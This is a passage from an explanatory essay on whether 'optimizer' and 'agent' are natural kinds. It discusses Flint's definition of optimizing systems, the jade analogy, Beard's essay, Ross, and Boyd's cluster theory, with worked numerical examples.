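The definition applies to a whole system, and Flint does not think every such system contains a part that does the optimizing. A person working to make money needs a liver, but Flint likens asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

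The table below applies the definition to seven systems. Flint analyses two of them, the ball and a team of people building a house. The last column gives a rough judgement, because no one has run an experiment asking people about all seven.

| System | What tends to happen | Meets Flint's definition? | Do people ordinarily recognise an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with building materials | A house goes up, even if someone removes a wall overnight | Yes | Yes |
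| Bacterium in a dish with sugar in one place | The bacterium ends up near the sugar | Yes | Uncertain, though biologists often do |
| Thermostat, heater and room | The room returns to the set temperature after a draught | Yes | Borderline |
| Natural selection in a steady environment | Birds' average beak size approaches the most useful size | Yes | Usually not |
| Delivery corporation with its staff and vans | Parcels arrive even when vans break down | Yes | Often, perhaps as shorthand for its members |
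| Chess program playing a weak opponent | Most positions lead to a win for the program | Yes | Often |
| Ball in a valley | The ball ends up at the bottom | Yes | No |

Several of these systems pass only in some environments. The same chess program would fail against a much stronger player, because most positions would no longer lead to a win. Natural selection passes only if the best trait stays the same for long enough. If each generation of birds closes 10% of the gap to the best beak size, a population that starts 10 millimetres away will be less than 1 millimetre away after 22 generations. If the food supply changes every few generations, the best size keeps changing and the population may never get close to it.

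### Where optimizers and agents part

The ball is the clearest case in which Flint's definition and ordinary recognition disagree. Measuring how much a system narrows the range of possible outcomes does not remove the disagreement, because this measure can rank a ball as a stronger optimizer than a thermostat. Suppose a thermostat can bring a room from anywhere between 5°C and 30°C to within half a degree of 20°C. It narrows the range by a factor of 25, or 4.6 bits. A ball that starts anywhere along 100 metres of slope and stops within a particular one-metre stretch narrows its range by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits.

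Flint's definition also differs from ordinary recognition in cases of failure, such as the person who never manages to pick a lock. People recognise an agent partly from what it is trying to do, whereas Flint's definition depends on what tends to happen. People also usually attribute a goal to one part of the scene, such as the bacterium, rather than to the bacterium and its dish together.

*Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, points out that most definitions count a system as optimizing whenever it moves towards an attractor, a state or set of states it naturally tends towards. Most people, however, are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive. One critic of Flint's essay proposed that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The critic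 argued that if a definition meant to identify dangerous AI left out learning, it would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which are dangerous for other reasons and need other remedies.

Another reader questioned whether the definition captures even optimizers. A program could find the lowest point of a curve in a single step by solving an equation. It would get the same answer as a program that repeatedly improved its guess, but it would have no series of guesses to disturb. People who agreed about every agent could still disagree about whether this program optimizes.

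If all observers separated the dog from the ball, that would not count against Flint's definition, because he intends it to cover more than agents, but it would not support the definition either. To show that "optimizer" is a shared category, researchers would have to find observers who group the dog, the thermostat and the ball together, and separate them from the satellite and the bottle cap. The experiments with infants, animals and networks did not test for this grouping. People expect a ball to roll back down and a dog to return to its bowl, but they could have learned these as separate facts about slopes and dogs.

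### How jade turned out to be two minerals

People regarded jade as a single kind of stone until the 1860s, when chemists found that the name covered two minerals. Nephrite is mainly a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are tough, take a good polish and are often green, so a carver could make the same bowl from either.

A survey of independent carvers, however large, would not have revealed the difference, because they relied on features that the two minerals share. Their category also had a physical basis, since both minerals consist of tightly interlocked crystals that make them hard to break. This real similarity could lead carvers to agree about jade even though it has no single chemical definition.

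The discovery did not settle how people should use the word. They went on calling both minerals jade, although they do not call pyrite gold just because it looks similar. Some philosophers say that jade is two natural kinds with one name. Others think it is also a natural kind for everyday purposes, since knowing that a stone is jade supports many useful predictions about it.

"Agent" could split in a similar way. A bacterium swimming towards sugar responds to conditions as it meets them, while a person who hears that a bridge will close tomorrow can plan a different route tonight. Both may reach their targets when someone adds an obstacle, so a barrier test could group them together. But a scientist who studied people and concluded that agents prepare for future obstacles would make wrong predictions about bacteria. If enough such generalisations failed, she might need one definition for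 systems that correct errors as they arise and another for systems that plan, even if everyone else kept using one word. More evidence that observers recognise both as agents would not show whether she needed two definitions, because the difference is in how the systems work.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

In *Agency is not a natural kind*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, SJ Beard (2026) argues that agency is a useful way of describing things but not a division in nature. For Beard, a natural kind reflects how the world is rather than people's interests, and has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things possess to different degrees. Agency seems to Beard to have neither. Human behaviour comes from a complicated mixture of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and the word "agent" is a convenient summary of that mixture. Beard's inspiration was the philosopher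 Derek Parfit's view that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how their memories and intentions are connected.

Beard mainly worries that people who see agency as a natural kind will look for its ideal form. They may decide that a true agent ranks every outcome on one scale and always chooses the highest, which makes real people look like defective agents. The usual argument for this ideal is that others can exploit anyone who lacks such a scale. Suppose a woman would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but has no preference between either of these and being a lawyer. Someone might persuade her to swap good writing for law, and then law for bad writing, which leaves her worse off. Beard replies that the woman can protect herself by refusing any change that is not a definite improvement, without ranking law against writing.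 She clearly pursues goals, so a definition that required a complete ranking would exclude an obvious agent.

One reader replied that a category is a natural kind if it is useful in science. By this standard, which the reader associated with Quine, agency is as natural as many other categories in biology. The reader also thought that exploitation was a matter of rationality, so someone could reject Beard's ideal agent and keep the concept of agency. *Natural kinds and concepts* likewise notes that scientists freely appeal to values and interests, and defend their accounts by how well they serve scientific aims. According to Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same*, Hilary Putnam thought that hidden structures usually determine natural kinds, but he too always insisted that what counts as a natural kind is relative to interests.

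Beard and the reader disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Beard accepts that agency is very useful for prediction, and that people's interests affect which boundaries seem clear. Beard's other examples of useful constructs include money, weeds and temperature, and temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a natural latent. A concept can therefore be a construct in Beard's sense even if a wide range of learners would come to use it.

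If usefulness is the standard, there may be no single best definition of an agent. A biologist studying how cells find food and an economist studying markets could each use the definition that worked best for them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, allows for this variety by describing agency broadly, as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and then distinguishing kinds and levels of it.

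Don Ross, by contrast, keeps a single concept but changes its central examples. Philosophers usually take competent adults as the model of an agent. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), Ross argues that people could apply the concept more consistently if they started from simple systems with goals and feedback, such as insects. Human beings would then be agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are. Insects might also be better examples because a moth's attraction to light is probably more constant than most people's plans, and so a better candidate for a natural latent.

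Ross puts consistency ahead of the strong intuition that people are the clearest agents, so his proposal is especially open to the charge of changing the subject. Kornblith's reply would help only if the property that makes insects agents also explained a good deal about people. A thermostat has feedback too, so Ross's definition would have to include it or give a reason to exclude it. Fulda's reason is that designers gave the thermostat its goal, whereas an organism's goals are its own. That would also exclude the chess program, but not the white blood cells that chase bacteria. Fulda presents biological agency as a theoretical term, not an analysis of the everyday one, so he can accept these results even if they sound odd.

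Agents may also form a cluster with no sharp boundary. In another online discussion, one participant described agents as things that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets. The participant counted a worm, a swarm of ants and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and considered a thermostat at most a very weak agent. They preferred to discuss the agent-like properties of particular systems rather than classify borderline cases.

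A cluster can have a cause even if it has no sharp boundary. In the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, members of a kind share properties that tend to occur together. Roth quotes Kornblith's similar description of properties that support and reinforce one another. In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomes the theory and contrasts it with family resemblance, in which members of a group overlap in various ways, as relatives may share a nose or a chin.

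The difference matters for prediction. Suppose that 40 out of 100 systems learn and 40 plan. If the two properties were unrelated, about 16 systems would do both, and knowing that a system learns would leave the chance that it plans at 40%. If 35 did both, knowing that a system learns would raise that chance to about 88%. A connection is plausible because planning works better with an accurate model of the surroundings, and learning keeps the model accurate. But some systems do one without the other, such as older chess programs, which plan, and spam filters, which learn.

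Anyone who accepts the cluster view can stop looking for a definition that settles every case. A researcher could instead report how much a system learns, how far ahead it plans and which obstacles it can overcome. A court that needed a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose a cutoff, and it could not derive one from agreement that dogs are agents and rocks are not.
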